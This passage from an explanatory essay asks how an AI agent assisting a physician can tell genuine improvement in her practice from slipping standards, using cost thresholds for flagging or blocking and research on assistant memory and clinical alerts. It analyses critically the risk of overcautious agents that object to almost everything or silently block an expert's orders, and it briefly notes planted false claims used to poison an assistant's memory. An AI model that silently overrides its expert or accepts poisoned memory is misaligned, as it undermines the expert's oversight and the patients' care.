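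This means that widespread adoption is weak evidence for a new practice. An agent that had learned from doctors before they took up one of those 146 practices would have been right to object to the change. The 40% figure doesn't apply to medicine as a whole, though, because researchers are more likely to test practices they doubt.

An agent that resisted tight glucose control in 2001 would probably have saved lives. An agent that had learned a few years later would have defended the practice against the trial that discredited it, and its resistance to giving the practice up in 2009 would probably have led to some deaths. Both agents would have been defending whatever their doctors had been doing before, so the age of a standard doesn't show whether it deserves defending.

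The doctors who took up tight control in 2001 also had a reason, because a published trial supported it. By the definition used here, their change was evolution, although it turned out badly. An agent that objected merely because the practice was new would have been right by luck. A better objection would have been that the evidence came from a single hospital. A larger trial confirming the result would have weakened that objection, but not the objection that the practice was new to these doctors.

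### Limits the expert sets for herself

The case for an earlier standard is stronger when the expert asked for it in advance. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Some people with bipolar disorder similarly ask their doctors to treat a future episode even if they refuse at the time. The physician might tell her agent: "If I've been on shift for more than twelve hours, don't let me send a patient home unexamined unless a second doctor agrees."

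Unlike her record, this instruction gives the agent her decision about how to handle a lapse, made while she was rested and had that lapse in mind. It also identifies the cause she is worried about, so the agent doesn't have to guess whether a hasty discharge at the end of a long shift means her standard has evolved.

She could still bind herself to a bad rule. "Never let me prescribe less than ten days" would stop her from cutting courses short when the ward is full, but it would also stop her from acting on a later trial that supported shorter courses. She would do better to restrict how she decides than what she decides. A rule that she must examine the patient before prescribing would make sense whether the right course was ten days, five or three.

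She also needs to be able to cancel the rule when she has learned something, such as from a new study, but not just because she is tired at the end of a long shift. Requiring a day's notice can do this, since she can't drop the rule on the spot. The rule should probably also expire after a year unless she renews it, so that she isn't bound by one she has forgotten.

Even a sensible rule will sometimes fail, for example after a major accident, when there may be no second doctor to ask and patients may need the beds at once. An emergency override, which a colleague reviews the next day, would let her act without making the rule meaningless. The rule exists partly to protect her patients, so the hospital may have reasons to keep some version of it even after she cancels hers.

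### How sure the agent should be

Without such an instruction, the agent has to act on a probability. Let p be the probability that a departure is erosion. Let C<sub>false</sub> be the cost of a false alarm, and C<sub>miss</sub> the cost of a miss. If the agent intervenes, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C<sub>false</sub>. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C<sub>miss</sub>. It should intervene when doing nothing would cost more:

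$$p \times C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p) \times C_{\text{false}}$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If missing a case of erosion is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the agent should intervene once the probability of erosion reaches 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, even though the change is then nine times as likely to be evolution. This is the strongest argument for a protective agent, and it doesn't depend on the old standard usually being right.

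But it treats every intervention alike, and a flag and a block have very different consequences. Suppose losing the improvement does a patient 10 points of harm and a case of erosion does 90, which keeps the ratio at nine to one. As in the earlier example of the selective agent, the physician examines 80% of the agent's flags, corrects every case of real erosion she examines, and wrongly accepts a quarter of the false alarms she examines.

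A false flag then loses 0.8 × 0.25 × 10 = 2 points of improvement. Her time and attention add 1 point, for a total loss of 3. A correct flag prevents 0.8 × 90 = 72 points of harm, because she never looks at the other fifth. The threshold for a flag is therefore 3/(3 + 72), or 4%.

A wrongful block always denies the patient the improvement, a loss of 10 points. Suppose the delay and the staff time spent on the block add another 20. A correct block prevents all 90 points of harm. The threshold is then 30/(30 + 90), or 25%.

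At 25%, though, a block is only better than doing nothing, and the agent could raise a flag instead. A flag has an expected cost of 3(1 − p) + 18p, where the 18 points come from the erosion she overlooks. A block costs 30(1 − p). The block is the better choice only when

$$30(1-p) < 3(1-p) + 18p$$

which means that p must be above 60%.

| Probability that the departure is erosion | Best response |
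|---|---|
| Below 4% | Say nothing |
| 4% to 60% | Flag |
| Above 60% | Block |

By the thresholds in this table, the selective agent's precision of 30% is enough for a flag but only half of what a block would need. About 3% of the departures it leaves alone are erosion, which is just below the threshold for a flag.

The point at which a block beats a flag depends heavily on how many flags she examines. If she examined only 25% of them, as she did with the broad agent, that point would be about 30% instead of 60%. A hospital that finds its doctors ignoring flags may therefore conclude that it should block orders, though cutting false alarms might make blocks unnecessary.

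### Delay and reversibility

The costs also depend on how long a decision can wait and whether anyone can undo it. The next table gives the threshold at which a block is better than doing nothing in four invented cases. The first case uses the figures above.

| Case | Cost of a wrongful block | Cost of a miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A patient goes home with no follow-up** | 30 | 90 | 25% |
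| **A patient stays in hospital, so staff can extend a short course on day five** | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| **A patient needs an emergency drug and could die waiting for approval** | 810 | 90 | 90% |
| **A surgeon plans to remove an organ next week, and a colleague can review the plan tomorrow** | 5 | 495 | 1% |

In the second case, the agent can wait, because nobody has to decide today whether the patient will need more than five days. In the last one, a pause does almost no harm and a mistake is permanent, so even a small doubt justifies stopping the operation until someone has looked at it. The same agent may need both thresholds on the same ward. A hospital that sets one level of caution for every decision will get at least one of these cases badly wrong.

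These thresholds treat each decision separately, but a mistake about a change in practice affects every similar patient until somebody corrects it. The harm therefore grows with the number of cases, as in the earlier formula for the cost of delay. With eight patients a month and the original costs of 10 and 90 per patient, a false alarm that the physician gets corrected within a month affects 8 patients and totals 80 points. Erosion that goes unnoticed for a year affects 96 patients and totals 8,640 points. Using these totals lowers the threshold from 10% to 0.9%.

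If the agent blocks a change silently, its mistake could outlast the expert's. A false alarm loses 960 points if nobody discovers for a year that the software has been changing five days back to ten. A miss loses 720 points if colleagues would have spotted the erosion within a month. This raises the threshold to 57%. The agent therefore needs much better evidence to act without the expert's knowledge, because she can't help correct a mistake she can't see.

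All of this assumes that the agent's probabilities are well calibrated. If it assigns a 70% chance of erosion to departures that are erosion only 20% of the time, it will block orders that it should only flag. An agent that has only a list of orders has little basis for estimating these probabilities, and a record of how often its past flags were right would be a better guide than its own confidence.

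The hospital will probably also decide how much each kind of error counts. If a patient relapses after a short course, the family may complain and a lawyer may ask why nobody stopped the doctor, but usually nobody complains about five days of unnecessary antibiotics. A hospital that counts only the harm it hears about will treat false alarms as nearly harmless, and under the formula, its agents will object to almost everything.

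## How can an agent follow real improvement without letting erosion through?

The thresholds for flagging and blocking depend on how likely a change is to be erosion, which an agent can only estimate from the information it has. If evolution and erosion look alike in that information, the agent can't keep both false alarms and misses rare, no matter how it processes the information. Most useful designs therefore give the agent additional information, and each has its own drawbacks.

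### A limit on every rule

*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) quantifies this limit for AI assistants that remember a user's preferences. When a new statement contradicts an old one, the assistant has to decide whether the user has really changed their mind or someone else has planted a false claim.

The same reasoning works for an agent that accepts some of an expert's departures and resists the rest. The share of evolution it accepts is 1 minus its false-alarm rate, and the share of erosion it accepts is its miss rate. These two shares can't differ by more than evolution and erosion differ in what the agent sees. Statisticians measure that difference with the total variation distance (TV), which runs from 0 when the two look identical to 1 when they never overlap. So

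$$(1 - \text{false-alarm rate}) - \text{miss rate} \le \text{TV}$$

which rearranges to

$$\text{false-alarm rate} + \text{miss rate} \ge 1 - \text{TV}$$

Suppose the physician's agent sees only the length of each antibiotic course. Among her departures from ten days, 60% of the improvements are five-day courses and 40% are seven-day courses, while the erosion is split evenly between the two. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.1, so the share of improvements the agent resists and the share of erosion it lets through must add up to at least 90%. If it resists only 10% of her improvements, it lets through at least 80% of the erosion.

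Suppose the agent can also see whether she examined the patient before treatment ended, which she did in 90% of the cases of evolution and 30% of the cases of erosion. Based on this fact alone, TV is 0.6, and the minimum falls to 40%. The agent can reach that minimum by accepting a departure if she examined the patient and rejecting it otherwise, with 10% false alarms and 30% misses.

The inequality also applies to erosion because its proof doesn't depend on the source of either kind of change. Hossain and colleagues also prove a worst-case version, which assumes an opponent who makes false updates look as genuine as possible. That version doesn't apply to erosion, because fatigue involves no such opponent.

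More information can matter more than better tuning. In one study of 480 matched pairs of genuine and planted updates, any rule using only a statement's source and the time since the user last confirmed the old preference would have error rates adding up to an estimated minimum of 66%. A filter on source already matched that minimum. But a classifier that read the whole history did well enough to show that the best possible rule using that history would have error rates adding up to at most about 39%.

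### Six ways to handle a contradiction

Hossain and colleagues built a system, also called CAPTURE, and compared it with other kinds of memory on 480 simulated conversations.

| Type of memory | Genuine updates followed | False updates admitted |
|---|---|---|
| **Favours recent statements** | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| **Accepts only what comes directly from the user** | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| **Simpler model trained on the same examples as CAPTURE** | 82.1% | 12.4% |
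| **CAPTURE** | 83.5% | 8.9% |

The false updates in this table are sarcastic remarks, typos and weak hints rather than planted claims. Of the cases in the test, they most resemble a single hurried order that the physician wouldn't defend the next day. The memory that favours recent statements follows slightly more genuine updates than CAPTURE, but it accepts more than four times as many false ones.

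CAPTURE can respond to new evidence in six ways, and the physician's agent could use all of them.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| **Keep the old rule** | She orders five days once, by mistake, and corrects it |
| **Add a rule** | She starts treating a disease that her record doesn't cover |
| **Narrow the old rule** | She wants five days for most patients but still ten for some |
| **Revise the old rule** | She wants five days for everyone |
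| **Hold the change for confirmation** | She has ordered five days once, and it may not happen again |
| **Ask her** | The evidence fits several of these explanations |

CAPTURE overwrites a long-standing preference only after two clear statements from the user in separate sessions, or three in one session. A change awaiting confirmation can't affect its answers, and CAPTURE drops the change if nothing confirms it within 14 days. The physician treats about four pneumonia patients in two weeks, so a 14-day hold would mean about four more ten-day drafts for her to correct.

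Repetition shows only that a change is real, not that it is an improvement. The physician would also pass this test by cutting courses of treatment short on two busy Fridays.

Much of CAPTURE's advantage came from the training examples, since the simpler model in the table achieved most of it too. Hossain and colleagues could label those examples because they had decided in advance which updates were genuine. The physician's record has no such labels. The data were also largely synthetic. Language models wrote the conversations, and people checked 300 of the 2,400.

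CAPTURE's advantage shrank on other data. On HorizonBench, the test of changing preferences described earlier, it scored 0.78 for revising beliefs, compared with 0.79 for the memory that favours recent statements. The researchers also replayed the chat histories of 40 real people. A judge preferred CAPTURE's answers to those of an assistant without memory 67.5% of the time, and preferred those of a memory that replaces old statements with new ones 63.0% of the time.

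### Asking the expert why

A question can give the agent information that no order contains. Hossain and colleagues work out when it is worth asking. They assign a penalty of 1 to each mistake and κ to each question, and ε is the chance that the answer is wrong. The agent should ask when its chance of being wrong without asking is greater than κ + ε. If κ is 0.05 and 8% of answers are wrong, that threshold is 13%.

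But the result assumes that answers are equally reliable for genuine and false changes. This is reasonable when the question is about the user's own taste, but much less so for erosion, because a physician whose standard has slipped may believe that it hasn't.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a departure is erosion, and the agent asks her whether she had a good reason for it. If 8% of her answers are wrong, whether the departure is erosion or evolution, a "yes" lowers the probability of erosion to about 1%. But if she says yes in 95% of the cases of evolution and 60% of the cases of erosion, a "yes" lowers it only to 6.6%. The agent would do better to ask for something it can check, such as which trial she is relying on and what she found when she examined the patient.

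Requiring a reason for every order probably won't produce good answers. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examines rule-based allergy warnings at a large hospital in Alabama. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of 101,492 warnings in 2023, and each time the software asked for a reason. The most common choice, at 42.8%, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions". Physicians told the researchers that they often picked a meaningless reason, such as the default.

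Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville tried a lighter way to collect feedback on its alerts. According to VUMC News' *Clickbusters program takes on EHR alert fatigue* (2020), the alerts came with a smiling, a neutral and a sad face, and clicking one opened a box for an optional comment. This takes a busy clinician almost no effort, but the hospital gets feedback only from people who choose to respond.

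The physician's agent should ask about a change in practice once, not about every order that follows from it. If each explanation takes three minutes, justifying eight five-day courses would take her 24 minutes a month, while explaining the new practice once would take three. CAPTURE's settings allow the agent about one question in every twelve interactions.

Agents may not learn when to stop asking, though. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) present MemPABench, which tests whether personal assistants learn how people want to be helped, including when to ask before acting. Its four simulated users, based on sitcom characters, each work with an assistant for 99 sessions over four simulated months. Assistants that searched past conversations were no better at choosing the right behaviour than assistants with no memory. Even with the correct preference available, assistants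 had trouble overriding their default behaviour. The physician might tell her agent to stop asking about five-day courses and find that it asks again the next week.

### Limiting a change to certain cases

The old and new standards can each be right for different patients. The physician might want five days for someone who has recovered by then and ten for someone who still has a fever. When a simulated user's preferences depended on the situation, CAPTURE narrowed the old rule in 71% of cases. The memory that replaces old statements with new ones narrowed it in only 4%.

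Narrowing also limits the damage if the agent accepts a bad change. If it accepts five-day courses only for typical pneumonia, a hurried five-day order for a more dangerous infection will still stand out.

An agent can set the limits too wide or too narrow. In Li and colleagues' tests, assistants that kept their memory in files chose the right behaviour more often than those without memory, but they also applied preferences in the wrong situations. An overly cautious agent might accept five-day courses only for patients who closely resemble the first few, and the physician would then get the same false alarm for each new group of patients.

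*KUPAS MASTER*, the Chinese platform that extracts experience from practitioners' files and interviews, handles uncertain limits sensibly. Each rule lists when it applies and any exceptions. The agent treats each condition as true, false or unknown, and uses the rule only when its conditions are true. If one is unknown, the agent can ask for the missing fact. If the physician's chart doesn't show whether a patient still has a fever, her agent would ask about it instead of assuming the patient should get ten days. However, someone has to specify the conditions, and every gap in a chart can lead to another question.

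### Storing reasons and dates with each rule

An agent that has only old orders can't tell which ones still represent the expert's standard. *KUPAS MASTER* therefore separates cases from the rules that people or software derive from them. A case includes what the expert noticed, concluded and did, and what happened afterwards. A rule has a version number, sources and a status of candidate, reviewed, active, suspended or retired. Correcting a rule creates a new version linked to the old one, while the original cases stay in the record. The physician's two years of ten-day orders would remain available as history, but the agent would no longer use them to decide what to draft.

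The platform also tracks which procedures depend on each rule. If the hospital schedules a follow-up call for the day after a ten-day course of treatment ends, changing the course to five days should prompt someone to move the call.

In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a memory that stores beliefs about a user instead of excerpts from past conversations. It records the evidence for each belief, the situations the belief covers and its status: active, superseded by a newer preference, or retracted because the user no longer wants the assistant to use it. When a customer wants oat milk for a single delivery, for example, the memory keeps the instruction but limits it to that order. A similar record could keep an agent from treating one unusual prescription as the physician's new standard.

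HabitusMem rewrites its beliefs from the raw history whenever a new request or new evidence arrives, so an early misreading doesn't have to persist. Agents using it outperformed agents with other memory systems on two tests, one of them VitaBench 2.0, the source of the spicy-food example. Lu and colleagues attribute its better answers mainly to training it to select the beliefs that matter for each request. During that training, they checked the example beliefs for format but not for truth.

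A stored reason can also be wrong. A language model that reads two years of ten-day orders can easily invent a plausible explanation that the physician never had in mind. *KUPAS MASTER* keeps practitioners' own explanations separate from those proposed by a model, but people still have to check them. In a sample from eight practitioners, the software had finished its review of 818 candidate rules and other items. People had verified 9 of them, and 331 were waiting. A physician with a queue like that would probably start approving items without reading them.

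### Giving rules an expiry date

CAPTURE lets beliefs fade unless something confirms them. By default, a lasting preference loses half its strength in about 69 days, a preference tied to one project in a week, and a passing goal in a day and a half. Fading stops old information from keeping its full weight, but these rates would be too fast for a hospital. If the physician treats a rare disease once a year, her rule for it would have less than 3% of its strength left when the next patient arrived.

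Fading could also contribute to erosion. Suppose the agent treats each examination as confirmation of the rule that the expert examines patients before treatment ends. If she stops examining them, the rule will weaken, and eventually the agent will stop noticing that the examinations are missing.

An expiry date would be safer if it triggered a review instead of deleting the rule. Until someone reviews an expired rule, the agent could still use it to flag but not to block. Vanderbilt's informatics team already reviews each of its alerts once or twice a year.

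### Checking current evidence

An agent that can read trials and guidelines has grounds to accept a five-day order unlike any in the physician's record. For one hypertension specialist, *KUPAS MASTER* stores the versions of two Chinese guidelines from 2024 and links their passages to the fields in a follow-up record. When a new guideline comes out, such links could help people find the rules to review.

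Published evidence can also mislead an agent. Official advice can stay out of date for years, as it did for cephalosporins, so an agent that waits for a guideline will resist some good changes. A new trial can be wrong, as the one on tight glucose control was, and an agent that accepts any published trial will approve some bad changes.

A sound trial doesn't show that the physician is applying it properly. If she has begun to cut courses short because the ward is full, she may still sincerely cite the trial. So the agent has to compare her patients and her way of working with the conditions in the trial.

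### Judging by outcomes

Outcomes can show whether a departure from the expert's usual practice worked, however large the departure. Masud and colleagues used a simple version of this idea to look for false allergy warnings. In 70% of the warnings, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the warning, and in 52%, the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded. The researchers suggest that software might safely suppress 52% to 70% of the warnings, because these patients presumably tolerate the drug.

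Prescribers overrode 98.9% of the warnings about drugs that the patient had received before and 98.8% of the rest, so overrides gave almost no clue as to which group a warning belonged to. A system that learned only from overrides would have treated nearly every warning as useless, including any that were correct.

But a patient who received a drug may not have tolerated it. A reaction may be delayed or go unrecorded, and vancomycin can cause one in a patient who took it safely before. Masud and colleagues didn't confirm that the earlier doses were harmless, so they recommend checking this before suppressing any warnings. Alternatively, they propose showing the patient's history in the warning so the prescriber can judge.

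One expert's outcomes also accumulate slowly. If 50 patients in a row recover after five-day courses, the true relapse rate could still be nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that it was below 1%, the physician would need about 300 patients without a relapse, which would take about three years. Her agent therefore also needs results from trials and from colleagues' patients, and faster signs of trouble such as missed examinations.

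The agent should decide in advance what would count as a bad result. *KUPAS MASTER* describes a platform that saves each prediction with its date, the information available at the time and the version of the rule behind it. The platform compares the prediction with the outcome only if the action took place, and it doesn't count an event as absent until the observation period ends. The physician could record how many patients she expects to return within 30 days, so that neither she nor the agent can adjust the target later.

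### Finding and retiring bad rules

Some wrong rules will survive all of this, so somebody has to look for them. Hospitals have done this with alerts that people wrote by hand. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, by McCoy, Russo and colleagues, describes a programme at Vanderbilt called Clickbusters. In 2020, the hospital had 419 alerts, which appeared 488,425 times a week. Clinicians accepted 1.5% of them.

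Over two three-month rounds, 24 volunteers each chose one or more alerts to investigate. They looked at how often clinicians accepted each alert, why the hospital had created it, what users had written when they overrode it, and whether the medical evidence still supported it. They then discussed changes with the people affected, tested the changes and monitored the results. The organisers awarded points, and the top three scorers each won a golden mouse trophy.

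The volunteers reviewed 84 alerts. The hospital turned off 10, modified 42 and left 32 unchanged, which reduced alert appearances by 71,227 a week, or about 15%. One unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness accounted for 40,813 of those, and the volunteer who found it was a primary care doctor with no certification in building alerts. McCoy and colleagues don't report whether patients did better. The organisers spent about 120 hours preparing, and volunteers spent from 2 to more than 20 hours each.

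Bad alerts were similarly concentrated at Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, found that 11 of about 1,500 alerts caused nearly half of all overrides. One of the 11 warned staff when a patient wasn't in the right kind of isolation for an infection. It surged in April 2023, around the time the hospitals stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. The technical team found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it, but the hospital's practice had changed. The expert panel that reviewed the alert wasn't familiar with it. Al Wahsh and colleagues conclude that each alert needs someone who remains responsible for it after launch.

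Hospitals can't always remove the alerts that clinicians dislike. About half of the interruptions at Mayo Clinic came from alerts tied to regulations or other compliance rules. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports on a hospital that surveyed its doctors about 35 types of alert, then removed two but kept the one the doctors had ranked most problematic.

An agent that stores its rules as separate records would let a hospital do the same kind of review, starting with the few rules that cause the most overrides. If the rules exist only as patterns in thousands of old orders, the hospital has no specific rule to retire.

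### The physician's change, from order to outcome

Suppose the physician's agent uses all of these designs. It starts with the earlier estimate that 10% of her departures are erosion. It also takes into account that in 90% of cases of evolution and 30% of cases of erosion, she examines the patient before treatment ends.

When she first orders five days for typical pneumonia, the agent lets the order through, because the patient is in hospital and staff can still extend the course on day five. It treats the change as unconfirmed and keeps the ten-day rule. After her third five-day order, it asks her what has changed, which patients the change applies to, and what has to be true before treatment ends.

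**If the change is evolution**, she names the trial. She explains that five days is enough for patients whose fever has gone and who are breathing normally, and that she wants to treat the others for longer. The agent finds the trial, confirms that it studied patients like these, and updates its rules.

| | Old rule, narrowed | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Treatment** | Ten days | Five days |
| **Applies to** | Patients who are still ill on day five | Patients who have recovered by day five, confirmed by an examination |
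| **Evidence** | Two years of orders, and her explanation | The trial, and her explanation |
| **Review** | In one year | In one year |

On day five, the next patient's chart shows that she has done the examination. The probability of erosion falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.9} \approx 3.6\%$$

This is just below the 4% threshold worked out earlier, so the agent doesn't raise a flag. It now drafts five days for patients like this one. Changing her standard took her one conversation of a few minutes.

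**If the change is erosion**, she is discharging patients sooner to free up beds on a full ward. She has read the same trial, believes she is following it, and gives the same answers. The agent writes the same two rules, and is right to, because five days is good treatment for patients who have recovered.

On day five, though, the chart shows no examination. The probability of erosion rises to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 44\%$$

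The agent flags the missing examination and doesn't mention that she used to order ten days of treatment. She can resolve the flag by examining the patient. If the fever has returned, she continues the treatment, and the flag has kept the patient from going home too early.

Suppose the next patient's examination is also missing. If the two gaps were independent evidence, the probability of erosion would be about 84%, well above the 60% threshold for a block. But they might have the same innocent explanation, such as the ward recording examinations on a different form, so the agent should ask about them first. If the examinations aren't happening, the hospital could let the agent hold a discharge until any doctor has examined the patient. This would enforce the missing step while leaving the length of treatment to the physician.

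The agent would still miss the 30% of erosion cases in which she does examine the patient, perhaps too quickly to notice much. It would miss more if she learned that ticking a box in the chart is enough to prevent a flag. A rise in readmissions might eventually reveal the problem, but with eight patients a month, a colleague who sometimes sees them on the ward could well notice it sooner.
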